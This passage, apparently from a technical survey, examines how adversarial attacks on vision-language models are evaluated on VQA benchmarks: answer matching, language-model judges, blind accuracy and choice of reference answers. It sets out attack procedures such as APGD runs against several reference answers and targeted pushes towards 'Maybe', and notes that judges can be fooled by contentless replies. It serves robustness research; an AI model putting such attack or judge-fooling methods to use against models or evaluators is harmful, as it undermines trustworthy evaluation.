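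In the worst case, one change of format on A-OKVQA moved LLaVA-OV, a later LLaVA model, from second-lowest to first place, a difference of nearly 50 percentage points. On V\*Bench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B ranged from 72.65% to 81.71% and GPT-5.2-mini from 67.61% to 71.81%. Part of the cause is how models divide text into tokens, the units they read. Some models read "(A" as a single token, so the plain "A" token they are supposed to output never appears in the prompt.

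Rosenthal and colleagues also found that rankings with answer options agreed only weakly with rankings on free-text answers, so an attack result from one format may not hold in the other. Even within one format, changing the punctuation between the clean and attacked runs could cause a drop unrelated to the attack.

### Adding alternative answers to the list

Another remedy keeps exact matching but adds acceptable answers. Luo, Sampat and colleagues (2021), in *'Just because you are right, doesn't mean I am wrong'*, developed alternative answer sets (AAS) for GQA, a dataset with only one, automatically generated answer per question. They had checked 600 of its questions by hand and found that a synonym or a broader term would also have been correct for 9.1%, and that the reference answer was wrong for 6.7%.

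Their program builds a set for each reference answer in four steps:

1. Collect related words from two databases of word meanings, WordNet and ConceptNet, and from two kinds of word embeddings.
2. Take 50 sentences that contain the original answer and replace it with the candidate.
3. Use a language model to estimate, from 0 to 1, how well each original sentence supports the altered one. Average the 50 values and drop the candidate if the average is below 0.5.
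4. Keep the six best candidates.

The set for "batter" includes "batsman" and "hitter". A model that gives one of these answers earns that candidate's average from step 3 instead of full credit. Step 3 is meant to remove bad suggestions from the embeddings, such as "man" as an alternative to "woman".

| Dataset and model | Original score | Score with AAS |
|---|---|---|
| GQA, LXMERT | 60.06 | 64.55 |
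| GQA, ViLBERT | 60.13 | 64.39 |
| v2, LXMERT | 69.98 | 70.80 |
| v2, ViLBERT | 77.65 | 78.28 |

The gain on v2 is less than one point, which Luo and colleagues expected because v2 already has several answers per question. Both models had also learned the benchmark's style of answering, so the gain could be larger for a language model that hasn't learned it. But AAS adds only single words and short phrases, so it doesn't help when a model replies in a full sentence.

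Luo and colleagues also asked three people whether each alternative could replace the original answer. The automatic sets had an 80.5% overlap with the sets people approved. People judged only alternatives the program had already proposed, so they rejected roughly a fifth of them. The overlap doesn't measure how many good alternatives the program missed.

An advantage of AAS for attack tests is that the list is fixed before the attack, so the model's reply can't influence it. Its weakness is that each set depends only on the answer, not on the question or image. The set for "women" includes "woman" and "people". This is reasonable for "Who is wearing the dress?", but it would hide an attack that made the model detect one woman instead of two.

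### Asking a language model to rate the answer

*Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation* proposes LAVE (LLM-Assisted VQA Evaluation). A language model receives the question, the human answers, the answer to be scored and eight worked examples, but not the image. Yes/no questions have a separate set of examples. The model writes a short reason, then rates the answer 1 (incorrect), 2 (ambiguous or incomplete) or 3 (correct), which the program converts to 0, 0.5 or 1.

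Before this, the program removes any human answer given by less than a quarter as many people as the most common answer. In the earlier couch example, it would remove "bench" and "chair", so the judge would not see that anyone gave those answers, even though both still earn some credit under VQA accuracy.

The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation to compare LAVE with the judgements of the five people mentioned above. The correlation shows how similarly two measures order the answers. On the scale used here, 100 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

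| Answers | VQA accuracy | LAVE with GPT-3.5 | LAVE with Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60.13 | 68.91 | 64.99 |
| BLIP-2 on v2 | 71.54 | 74.25 | 71.19 |
| PromptCap on v2 | 65.82 | 71.99 | 64.18 |
| BLIP on v2 | 84.85 | 83.63 | 71.67 |
| BLIP-2 on VG-QA | 41.19 | 60.19 | 59.94 |
| Yes/no questions, all datasets | 91.37 | 88.40 | 78.32 |

The overall gain of almost nine points comes largely from VG-QA, where exact matching has only one reference answer. On v2 the gain is smaller, and with Flan-T5, an open model, there is none. LAVE is worse than exact matching on yes/no questions. In 38.42% of these, the human answers included both "yes" and "no", which made the ratings less reliable. The judge also sometimes accepted answers that people marked wrong, such as "tile" in response to "Is the floor made of wood?"

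The BLIP row matters most for attack tests because BLIP was wrong more often than the other models. People gave its answers an average score of 0.53, compared with 0.76 for BLIP-2 and PromptCap. The researchers explain that exact matching is good at identifying wrong answers, whereas a language model accepts some of them. For example, GPT-3.5 accepted "sink" as an answer to "What is this kind of sink called?" and "refrigerator" to "What does this device generally do?" A successful attack produces far more wrong answers than BLIP did, so LAVE's advantage on ordinary answers may well disappear in attack tests. However, BLIP made its mistakes without being attacked, and attacked models may make different kinds.

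### Later evaluators and checks on model judges

SFVE, Ji and colleagues' evaluator, converts the question and the model's reply into one list of numbers, and the question and the reference answer into another. It then measures how close the two lists are, rather than writing a rating. The researchers trained it to put synonyms and full-sentence versions of an answer close together, and to keep opposites apart.

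AVE is a collection of 3,592 replies from five models that three people scored from 0 to 10 for similarity to the reference answer. On this set, SFVE's rank correlation with the human scores was 58.1, and ChatGPT's was 20.3. ChatGPT's result isn't directly comparable with the 68.91 for LAVE with GPT-3.5, because AVE leaves out every reply that matches the reference exactly. Those replies are easy to score, so including them raises any judge's agreement with people. The prompts and the human task also differed.

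Similarity scores can make a large decline look small, so an attack evaluation that relies on them might understate the damage. Ji and colleagues tested a version of LXMERT whose training they had stopped early, which is a rough stand-in for a damaged model. It scored 19.5 on exact match, about half the fully trained version's 37.3. With BGE, a general-purpose similarity model, it scored 83.3, compared with 94.9 for the fully trained version. SFVE separated the two versions better, with scores of 43.6 and 67.9.

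Three papers from 2026 checked newer judges:

- *LogiScope-VQA* (2026), a benchmark about hazards in logistics, compared its judge with human experts on 100 open-ended questions. They agreed on more than 87%, and the judge repeated its own decisions more than 93% of the time.
- *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) asked four people to rate GPT-5-mini's judgements of 250 replies and reports a correlation of 0.82. Most of the disagreements came from superficial keyword matching or excessive leniency.
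- *MemLens* (2026), a test of long-term memory in vision-language models, compared a judge with fixed scoring rules. The judge's leniency raised accuracy by about 5 points but did not change the order of the top models.

These results are good enough for many comparisons between models. However, they concern ordinary replies, and lenient scoring that affects all models similarly distorts a ranking less than it distorts a measured drop in accuracy.

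### Using a model judge on attacked outputs

Suppose a judge accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, its measured accuracy is 0.95 × 80 + 0.10 × 20 = 78%. If an attack lowers the true accuracy to 10%, the measured accuracy falls to 0.95 × 10 + 0.10 × 90 = 18.5%. The measured drop is 59.5 points instead of 70, and even an attack that made every answer wrong would leave a measured accuracy of 10%.

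This calculation assumes that the judge's error rate is the same before and after the attack, which may not be true. An attack that produces plausible near misses, such as "bench" for "couch", could increase the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, which would understate the damage. Exact matching tends to overstate the damage, because it counts a correct answer as wrong when the wording changes.

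No published study appears to have compared a model judge with human judges on VQA answers produced under attack, so the size of either error is unknown. Attack studies still use model judges. *A Semantic Decoupling-Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added artificial rain and lighting changes to 300 COCO photographs and used a language model to judge the resulting captions and VQA answers. The 2024 paper with the short-answer instruction kept the benchmark's own score for v2, but had GPT-4o rate other replies from 1 to 10 for how much their meaning had changed.

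The effect of a lenient judge also depends on the type of attack. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) altered images so that models would describe them as a chosen target image. A language model rated the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1, and a rating of 0.5 or more counted as a success. A slightly more lenient judge could turn a failure rated 0.45 into a success, so leniency makes a targeted attack like this one look stronger. But it makes an untargeted attack on VQA look weaker, because the judge accepts answers that the attack has made wrong.

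The judge's instructions can also introduce bias. *VisInject* (2026) tells the judge which reply is to the clean image and which is to the attacked one, and this might encourage it to find damage. The order of the replies varies, so position shouldn't matter. In a check on 100 pairs, the judge's agreement with a second language model, Claude Opus 4.7, had a Cohen's kappa of 0.501, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa rose to 0.680 when the ratings were reduced to yes or no. The check doesn't show whether people would agree with either model.

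The text of a reply can also mislead a judge. Zhao, Liu and Yu (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judges sometimes accept replies with no real content, even when given the correct answer for comparison. The study used reasoning problems without images, but attacked models can also produce empty or meaningless replies. An evaluator can have the program mark such replies wrong before they reach the judge.

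According to the 2025 survey, a judge's decisions can also vary with updates to its underlying model and with the wording of its instructions. The clean and attacked replies should therefore go to the same version of the judge with the same prompt, without labels showing which were attacked. It also makes sense to score all replies with exact matching and have people check those where the two methods disagree. People should check some of the replies where the methods agree as well, since both can accept "yes" from a model that can no longer recognize anything in the image.

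## Measuring what a model can answer without the image

A model that always answers "yes" scores about 71% on the yes/no questions in v1 without using the image. A model that reads the question can guess better. Its language prior is what it can guess about the answer from the question alone, and its blind accuracy is its score when it sees the questions but not the images. Attack evaluators need to know the blind accuracy because an attack that only destroys visual information leaves the language prior intact.

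### Where language priors come from

Some priors come from the answers in the training data. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the v1 questions beginning with "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning with "How many". Workers strengthened these priors because they could see the image while writing the questions, so they mostly asked about a clock tower when there was one in it. "Yes" is the answer to 98% of questions beginning with "Is there a clock", and a model that says "yes" to every question beginning with "Do you see a" gets a VQA accuracy of 87% on them.

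Other priors come from general knowledge. Most bananas are yellow, and a language model has learned this from ordinary text before it is given any VQA questions. Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, quote a model's response to a v2 question about the colour of a toilet, asked without the image. The model reasoned that most toilets are white and correctly answered "white".

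The wording of a question can also hint at the answer. One question in *Seeing is Believing* (2026) is "What is unusual about the color of the rose in this image?", which suggests that the rose isn't red. In extreme cases the question contains everything needed to answer it. Joshi and colleagues found one about how many times someone writes the digit 2 when writing the numbers from 1 to 30.

Peng, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on the Language Modal in Visual Question Answering*, studied which part of a question's wording matters most. They split questions such as "What color is the flower?" into the opening words ("what color is") and the rest ("the flower"). A model trained on v2 questions without images scored 45.09% on complete questions, 31.73% on the opening words alone and 25.90% on the rest alone. When they trained it on only one part and tested it on complete questions,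 training on the rest gave the higher score, 35.68% compared with 33.33% for the opening words.

Peng and colleagues conclude that the rest of the question contributes more to the bias. Their evidence comes largely from models that were also given the image, and such a model can answer "the flower" correctly just from the flower in the image. The results without images suggest that both parts of the question matter.

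These sources overlap, since "yellow" is both what people know about bananas and a common answer in the training data. But they need different remedies, because new images can change how often each answer is correct but can't remove a model's general knowledge.

### The 2015 baselines

When Agrawal and colleagues introduced the VQA benchmark, they also measured accuracy without the image. Their question-only model read the question word by word with an LSTM, a type of neural network, and passed the result to a classifier. For comparison, they scored the three people per question who had answered without the image.

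| Open-ended questions, v1 | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for the question type | 37.54 | 71.03 | 35.77 | 9.38 |
| LSTM, question only | 48.76 | 78.20 | 35.68 | 26.59 |
| LSTM, question and image | 53.74 | 78.94 | 35.24 | 36.42 |
| Best model, question and image | 57.75 | 80.50 | 36.77 | 43.08 |
| People, question only | 40.81 | 67.60 | 25.77 | 21.22 |
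| People, question and image | 83.30 | 95.77 | 83.39 | 72.67 |

The question types in the first row are based on each question's opening words. Giving the most common answer for each type scores almost two thirds as high as the best model. A model given only the image scored 28.13%, lower than the 29.66% from always answering "yes".

For the LSTM, adding the image raised the score on yes/no questions by 0.74 points, so an attack that removed all the visual information could hardly have affected that score. The image slightly lowered the score on number questions, and nearly all of its benefit came from "other" questions. It raised the score on questions beginning "what color" from 33.37% to 43.53%, but lowered it on those beginning "how many" from 43.78% to 40.33%.

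When neither saw the image, people scored eight points lower than the LSTM. They had far more general knowledge, but they had not studied hundreds of thousands of the benchmark's answers. The gap gives a rough idea of how much training on those answers raises the score. Part of it probably comes from matching the word people usually write when several are correct, rather than from guessing the content better.

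### VQA v2: two images for each question

Goyal and colleagues built v2 to make such guessing less profitable. They looked for a second image for every question in v1, similar to the first but with a different answer:

1. A program found the 24 images most similar to the original, by comparing the features that an image-recognition network computed for each.
2. A worker saw these images with the question and its most common answer, and picked one for which the question made sense but the answer was different. For "What is the woman doing?", the new image had to show a woman.
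3. Ten other people answered the question for the new image, which gave it a ten-answer list of its own.

A model that sees only the question has to give the same answer for both images, so it should get one of them wrong. Balancing "yes" and "no" answers across the whole dataset would not have achieved this, because a model could still have learned that the answer to questions about clocks is usually "yes".

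Goyal and colleagues then tested several models on the validation questions of both versions. MCB, the strongest, had won the 2016 VQA competition.

| Model | Trained and tested on v1 | Trained on v1, tested on v2 | Trained and tested on v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 27.38 | 24.04 | 24.04 |
| Question only | 48.21 | 41.40 | 43.01 |
| LSTM with image | 54.40 | 47.56 | 51.62 |
| MCB | 60.36 | 54.22 | 59.14 |

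Every model trained on v1, except the one that always answers "yes", lost six or seven points on v2. After training on the larger v2, MCB recovered most of its loss, but the question-only model recovered less than two points. MCB's lead over the question-only model grew from 12 points on v1 to 16 on v2, so a good score depends more on the image on v2 than on v1.

A lot of the bias remained, however. These are the scores on v2's test questions:

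| Model | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 25.98 | 61.20 | 0.36 | 1.17 |
| Question only | 44.26 | 67.01 | 31.55 | 27.37 |
| MCB | 62.27 | 78.82 | 38.28 | 53.36 |

Always answering "yes" now scores 61.20% on yes/no questions, down from 71%. The question-only model scores 67.01% on these questions. A model without the image could score only 50% if each question had two images with opposite and unanimous answers.

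One reason is that many questions have no second image. For 22% of the v1 questions, workers said none of the 24 candidate images was suitable. This usually happened when the object was too small to appear in similar images or when a different answer would have been rare, as with a banana that isn't yellow. For about 9% of the questions, the most common answer was still the same for both images. The scoring rule probably adds to the problem, because a model can earn credit on both images with the same answer if people disagreed about one of them.

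The pairs also allow a stricter test, which counts how often a model answers correctly for both images. Goyal and colleagues ran it on the HieCoAtt model. After training on v1, the model was right about both images in 13.5% of the pairs and gave the same answer to both in 59.9%. After training on v2, these figures were 17.7% and 49.4%. The model scored 54.57% on v2 by the usual measure, so average accuracy does not show how rarely it could tell two similar images apart.

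### VQA-CP: different answers in training and testing

Answer frequencies in v2 are still similar in the training and test questions, so a model that learns these frequencies can score higher on the test. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) removed this advantage by dividing the existing questions differently between training and test sets. The resulting benchmark, VQA-CP (short for "changing priors"), has one version made from v1 and another from v2.

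They combined the training and validation questions, since the test answers are not public. They then grouped questions that had the same opening words and the same answer. For example, "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong to the same group if both answers are "white", but to different groups if one answer is "black". Each group went entirely into either the training set or the test set. They used a program to assign the groups so that nearly all the words in the test questions also occurred in training, and stopped adding to the test set when it held about a third of the data.

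In the version made from v1, the most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in training but "skiing" in the test. The photographs in both sets come from the same collection, so a model that recognises skiing should still answer correctly, but one that has learned to answer "tennis" will fail.

| Model | All, v2 | All, VQA-CP v2 | Yes/no, v2 | Yes/no, VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
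| Most common answer for the question type | 32.06 | 8.76 | 64.42 | 19.36 |
| LSTM, question only | 43.01 | 15.95 | 67.95 | 35.09 |
| LSTM, question and image | 51.61 | 19.73 | 73.06 | 34.25 |
| MCB | 59.71 | 36.33 | 77.91 | 41.01 |

Even MCB lost 23 points. On yes/no questions, all four models scored worse than random guessing because the answer they had learned to favor was usually wrong. On "other" questions, MCB's score fell less, from 51.76% to 40.57%.

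The new division created another regularity, which later methods exploited. An answer that is common for a question type in training is rare in the test, and the reverse is also true. Teney and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, criticised three practices in research on VQA-CP:

- Most methods relied on this reversal, for example by answering mostly "yes" where "no" had been the common answer in training.
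- VQA-CP has no official validation set, so many researchers chose their settings by looking at test results. This can build the reversal into a model without anyone intending it.
- To show that their methods still worked on ordinary questions, researchers trained a second copy on v2 and tested that. The copy they had trained on VQA-CP could be much worse on ordinary questions without anyone noticing.

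Teney and colleagues demonstrated the first problem with a method that does not use the image. For each of 65 question types, it counts how often each answer occurs in training, then draws an answer at random with probability proportional to the inverse of its count. On some question types, this random guessing beat the best published methods.

*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) examined two methods that train a model to rely on image regions people have marked as important. The methods raised a standard model's score on VQA-CP v2 from 40.1% to 48.2% and 49.1%. When Shrestha and colleagues replaced the marked regions with random ones, the scores were practically the same, at 48.1% and 49.1%.

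The methods seem to have helped by making the models forget what they had learned about the answers. With the correct regions, accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to 73.9% and 75.9%. Shrestha and colleagues got 48.9% accuracy with a much simpler method, which pushed the scores of all answers towards zero on 1% of the training data. They also found that, even with the correct regions, the models relied mainly on a relevant region for only about 30% and 20% of their correct answers.

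A high score on VQA-CP is therefore poor evidence that a model uses the image, although a large drop is still good evidence that it relies on answer frequencies. The test is also hard to apply to current models because its test questions come partly from v2's training set, so a model trained on v2 has already seen many of them with their answers.

### Blind tests of current models

Joshi and colleagues ran 27 models with 1 to 10 billion parameters on 33 datasets without the images, to build a cleaner collection called DatBench. They report that language priors are enough to answer over 70% of v2 questions, counting a question as answerable if at least one of the 27 models gets it right. The figure is therefore not comparable with the 44.26% of the question-only model above, and it is a poor guide to how well any single model does without the image.

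Joshi and colleagues themselves give the formula that shows how quickly such a count grows. If M models guess independently among N options, the probability that at least one is right is

1 − (1 − 1/N)^M

If 27 models guess independently on a yes/no question, the probability that at least one is right is practically 1. Real models don't guess independently because they share many of their priors, but a yes/no question still counts as answerable if just one model disagrees with the others. DatBench requires four to eight models to be right on several other datasets where lucky guesses are likely, but it treats VQA v2 as open-ended and requires only one.

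*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) gives a similar count for five models on other datasets. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly without the image. Leaving out one model reduced this to between 38.3% and 45.6%, depending on which.

An average over models is easier to interpret. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five models the questions from 18 benchmarks without the images and collected eight replies to each question. Average accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, which asks about school science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which has exam questions from many subjects. They then removed 40.7% of the 23,250 questions because average accuracy on them was above 50%, or above 80% for yes/no questions, which are easier to guess. The 18 benchmarks did not include V2.

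Results for single models vary just as much between datasets. In *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 59.3% on AI2D without images (84.5% with them), 40.5% on RealWorldQA (70.2%) and 26.6% on MMStar (62.1%). MMStar has four options per question, so the model's score without images was close to chance there. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), which controls how its questions are worded, six open models scored between 5.2% and 8.7% on the basic questions without images.

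DatBench also shows that number questions depend on the image more than the 2015 results suggested. On average across its models, the image added 60.2 points on counting tasks but only 13.0 in mathematics. The LSTM didn't benefit from the image on number questions, probably because it couldn't count. An attack may reduce a modern model's accuracy on these questions much more.

### Models that have trained on the benchmark

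Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, separate general knowledge from regularities in the benchmark. They give a language model, Qwen2-7B, the questions and answer options without images. They then divide the test set into five parts, train the model on four and test it on the fifth, repeating until they have tested it on every part. The score before training reflects what the model already knows, and any increase after training shows what it can learn from the other questions and answers.

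| Benchmark | Before training | After training on the other parts |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench generate questions from templates, which leaves strong patterns. The answer to more than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions is "2". Training didn't help on MMMU, but GPT-4o, a larger model, answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without images. Guessing on MMMU seems to depend mainly on general knowledge.

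A model can learn such patterns without training on the test questions. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 new questions made from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score with the video rose from 36.7% to 57.1%, and its score without the video rose almost as much, from 25.9% to 44.7%.

The same concern applies to attack tests on v2, because some of the most frequently attacked models were trained on it. LLaVA-1.5's training data includes v2 training questions, so the model may have learned the benchmark's answer frequencies as well as its short answer style. Blind scores for individual current models on v2 are hard to find, so evaluators have to measure them themselves. LLaVA-1.5 could plausibly score in the forties, as older question-only models did.

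Researchers can't measure what LLaVA can answer without the image by testing Vicuna, the language model it is built on. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) compared the two on exam questions that need no image. LLaVA did consistently worse, although both received the same text. Learning to use images had evidently changed how LLaVA handled text alone.

### Allowing for chance

Some questions will seem to need no image just by chance. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) estimated how many such questions there were in MMStar, whose designers had removed questions that language models could answer without the image. They ran three models on all 1,500 questions with and without images. On 303 questions (20.2%), as many models were right without the image as with it.

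Shuffling the blind results among the questions 999 times gave an estimate of the share that chance would produce. It kept each model's overall blind accuracy the same but broke the link between the model's two results on each question. The average share after shuffling was 17.0%, so only 3.2 percentage points of the original share were more than coincidence. The excess was largest in mathematics and in science and technology, where general knowledge is most likely to help.

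Even among the 303 questions, some cannot be answered without the image. All three models were wrong both times on 164 of the 303, and all three were right without the image on only 26.

The method did not work well on yes/no questions. Degtiarev and colleagues tried it on HallusionBench, which consists entirely of such questions, and ranked the questions by how much the image helped. The ranking was no better than chance at identifying the questions that the designers had meant to depend on the image. An evaluator applying the method to v2 should therefore be cautious about its results on yes/no questions, which make up well over a third of the benchmark.

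### How to measure blind accuracy

For an attack test, the evaluator needs the blind accuracy of the attacked model on the attacked questions:

1. Select the same questions as for the attack. A sample of 500 may contain more yes/no questions than the full benchmark, which would raise its blind accuracy.
2. Keep the prompt, the generation settings and the scoring program the same. This includes any instruction to answer briefly and the order of image and question. On MMStar, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 62.1% with the image first and 45.3% with the question first.
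3. Remove or replace the image and run the model again.
4. Report the score overall and for each answer type. Add the score for always saying "yes" and the score for giving the most common training answer to each question type.
5. Count empty replies, refusals and other replies without an answer separately.

Small samples make the results by answer type uncertain. With 500 questions and a score near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about four percentage points. For the 190 or so yes/no questions among them, the margin is about seven points.

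Refusals can make blind accuracy misleadingly low. In the MMStar audit, 67.5% of gpt-5-nano's replies without the image contained no recognisable choice, against 1.1% for Ristretto-3B. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, GPT-5.5 returned nothing in 78.9% of cases. A model that answers only 40% of the questions and gets 60% of those right has a blind accuracy of 24%, but it might guess far more often when given an image that an attack has made useless. Reporting both the 24% and the 60% shows how much refusals lower the score. The 60% isn't a reliable estimate for the whole sample either, because the model may have answered only the questions that were easy to guess.

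There are several ways to withhold the image, and they can give different results.

| Method | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| No image | The model receives only the question | Some models refuse or don't accept such input |
| Blank image | Works with models that require an image | "Black" or "0" may be a correct description of it |
| Image from another question | Looks like normal input | May happen to show the right answer |

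*Seeing without Looking* (2026) uses a black image for all models because some don't accept a question without an image. But a model can still describe a black image. If the question is "How many dogs are there?", the answer "0" may come from the black image, whereas a guess from the question alone would more likely be "1" or "2".

Using a blank image can give very different results from using no image, depending on the model. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) tested models on choosing driving actions from pictures of a road. SmolVLM, a small model, chose the same action as it did for the real picture in 90.3% of cases when given a grey rectangle, but in only 9.7% when given no image. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the figure was 39.6% under both conditions.

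Evaluators with full access to a model can also replace the image tokens directly. For its no-image test, *Learning to Look* (2026) uses as many image tokens as the real picture would produce, but fills them all with the same placeholder and bypasses the part of the model that processes images. The input keeps its usual length and contains no black rectangle for the model to describe.

To create mismatched images, *Learning to Look* sorts the questions by image and pairs each image with the question halfway around the list from its own, skipping any pair that comes from the same image. A mismatched image is probably the closest comparison for an attack test, where the model also receives what looks like an ordinary photograph. But chance matches are common on the VQA benchmark, because many of its photographs show people and many answers are "yes". Testing with a blank image as well shows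 how much the result depends on the choice of replacement image.

The second image in a v2 pair is unsuitable for measuring blind accuracy because workers chose it to have a different answer. A model that uses this image should get most questions wrong when the evaluator scores its replies against the first image's ten-answer list. A high score would show that the model is not using the image.

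## Choosing the answer an attack works against or towards

An untargeted attack makes one reference answer less probable, but the benchmark supplies ten per question, and they often differ. A targeted attack needs a target answer, which could be almost any text. The benchmark doesn't specify which answer to use in either case, and both choices can change the result considerably.

### Lowering one answer out of ten

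In the couch example, five people answered "couch", three "sofa", one "bench" and one "chair". Suppose an untargeted attack works against "couch" and changes the model's probabilities as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Answer | Averaged score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| couch | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| sofa | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| bench | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| chair | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
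| bed | 0 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| all others | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The attack raises the loss for "couch", −log P, from 0.36 to 2.53, so it worked well by that measure. But the model now answers "sofa", and its VQA accuracy falls only from 1.0 to 0.9. Someone who saw only the accuracy would think the model had withstood the attack, although a different attack with the same budget might have made it answer "bed".

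The reference answer may also differ from the model's original answer. An evaluator who draws one of the ten answers at random gets "couch" only half the time. If the draw is "chair", the attack can reduce the probability of "chair" from 0.04 to 0.01 while the model still answers "couch". On a yes/no question with nine "yes" answers and one "no", the draw is "no" one time in ten, and an attack against "no" then pushes the model towards "yes", which earns full credit.

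Yes/no questions on which annotators split evenly are harder still, because both answers earn full credit and making one less probable tends to produce the other. The model loses points only if it answers something other than yes or no.

### The answers evaluators have chosen

Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, used the simplest method, drawing one human answer per question as the reference. They attacked OpenFlamingo, an open model that replies in free text, on 1,000 questions each from OK-VQA and VizWiz. They ran 500 iterations of APGD, a version of PGD that adapts the step size.

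Schlarmann and Hein noticed that the answer list for a VizWiz question often included "unanswerable" alongside accurate answers from other people. Suppose four people wrote "unanswerable" and six wrote "soup can". An attack against "unanswerable" could make the model more likely to say "soup can", which is correct. They therefore added a rule that "unanswerable" could be the reference only if more than half of the people had given it.

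An attack that used only one answer made nearly all of the model's replies wrong. With ε = 1/255 and no example images in the prompt, accuracy fell from 34.72% to 1.92% on OK-VQA and from 17.94% to 3.05% on VizWiz. The altered pixels evidently affected much more than that one answer. In a captioning test with the same ε, the model described one picture as "Banana for drink" before the attack and "A pug in an onion" afterwards.

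So the choice of reference answer may matter little when the model has no defence and the search is long. It matters more when a model holds out for longer. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, were testing such models. CLIP is the image encoder in both OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, and they had trained a hardened version, FARE, whose output changes less when someone alters the image. Their evaluation has three stages:

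1. Attack the five most frequent of the ten human answers in turn, for 100 rounds each. These runs use half precision, which stores numbers with fewer digits and is faster. A question whose score has reached 0 needs no further attacks.
2. Attack the remaining questions again at single precision, which is slower but stronger.
3. Run targeted attacks towards "Maybe" and then "Word". On TextVQA they used only "Maybe", having found the second target unnecessary.

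Five answers cover the whole couch list and most other lists, but not the list for "Where is the dog?", where nine different answers would each earn some credit.

Covering the list still doesn't guarantee a wrong answer, because each run in the first stage works against a single answer. The runs against "couch" and "sofa" may each end at the other word. The third stage helps by making "Maybe" much more probable. Since the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1, this reduces the total for everything else, including every answer on the list. The model doesn't have to say "Maybe", because any reply that isn't on the list scores 0. The evaluator can also use this stage to attack a yes/no question on which people split six to four. It works less well if one of the ten people wrote "maybe", which then scores 0.3.

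### How much the stronger attacks change the result

Schlarmann and colleagues compared their sequence with the 2023 attack on 200 samples from v2, using OpenFlamingo with the original and the hardened encoder.

| Encoder | ε | Accuracy under the 2023 attack | Accuracy under the 2024 sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 2/255 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| Original CLIP | 4/255 | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 38.0 | 26.3 |
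| FARE | 4/255 | 29.8 | 21.4 |

The newer sequence removed nearly a third of the accuracy that the hardened model had kept under the older attack. Testing with only the older attack would have overstated the protection by 11.7 points at the smaller budget and 8.4 at the larger.

The longer list of reference answers isn't the only reason for this. The newer sequence also makes several attempts on each question, and repeated attempts would find more failures even if they all worked against the same answer. It also adds the two targeted attacks and mixes half and single precision, where the older attack uses single precision throughout. Despite the extra attempts, it took 40 minutes on average, while the older attack took just over five hours.

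To isolate the effect of the list, an evaluator would have to compare five attacks on one answer with one attack on each of five answers, using the same precision and number of attempts. Neither paper reports such a test.

Malik and colleagues used a similar pair of attacks in 2026, and their results show that the weaker attack can also hide differences between defences. They tested LLaVA with several hardened encoders at ε = 8/255. These included Sim-CLIP, which is a retrained CLIP like FARE, and AdvXL-H, which was trained against attacks from the start on a very large collection of images and captions.

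| Encoder in LLaVA | Not attacked | One reference answer | Several answers, stronger sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | 67.10 | 35.72 | 19.12 |
| Sim-CLIP | 65.08 | 36.14 | 21.76 |
| AdvXL-H | 65.78 | 35.30 | 30.32 |

With one reference answer, the three encoders score within a point of each other, with AdvXL-H last. Under the stronger sequence, AdvXL-H leads by more than eight points. The middle column alone therefore gives no reason to choose it as a defence.

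Malik and colleagues also retested a defence that changes only the prompt, for instance by warning the model that someone may have altered the image. Earlier researchers had found that this helped, but they had used the weaker attack. Under the stronger attack, it helped an otherwise undefended LLaVA very little.

### Recent evaluations with no reference answer

Evaluators have not settled on one method since then. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) reports VQA accuracy under APGD and follows the 2024 procedure for its targeted attacks. Other recent work doesn't use a human answer as the reference, and its results are very different.

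In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) attacked LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision on 500 questions from VQA v2. They maximized the model's "internal loss", but their formula contains only the image and the question, so it is unclear which text the attack made less probable. At ε = 2/255, they ran only five rounds.

LLaVA's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 80.4% at that budget and was still 79.0% at 8/255. A smaller LLaVA with the same kind of encoder scored 0 at 8/255 in the stronger test by Malik and colleagues. Model size probably explains little of the difference.

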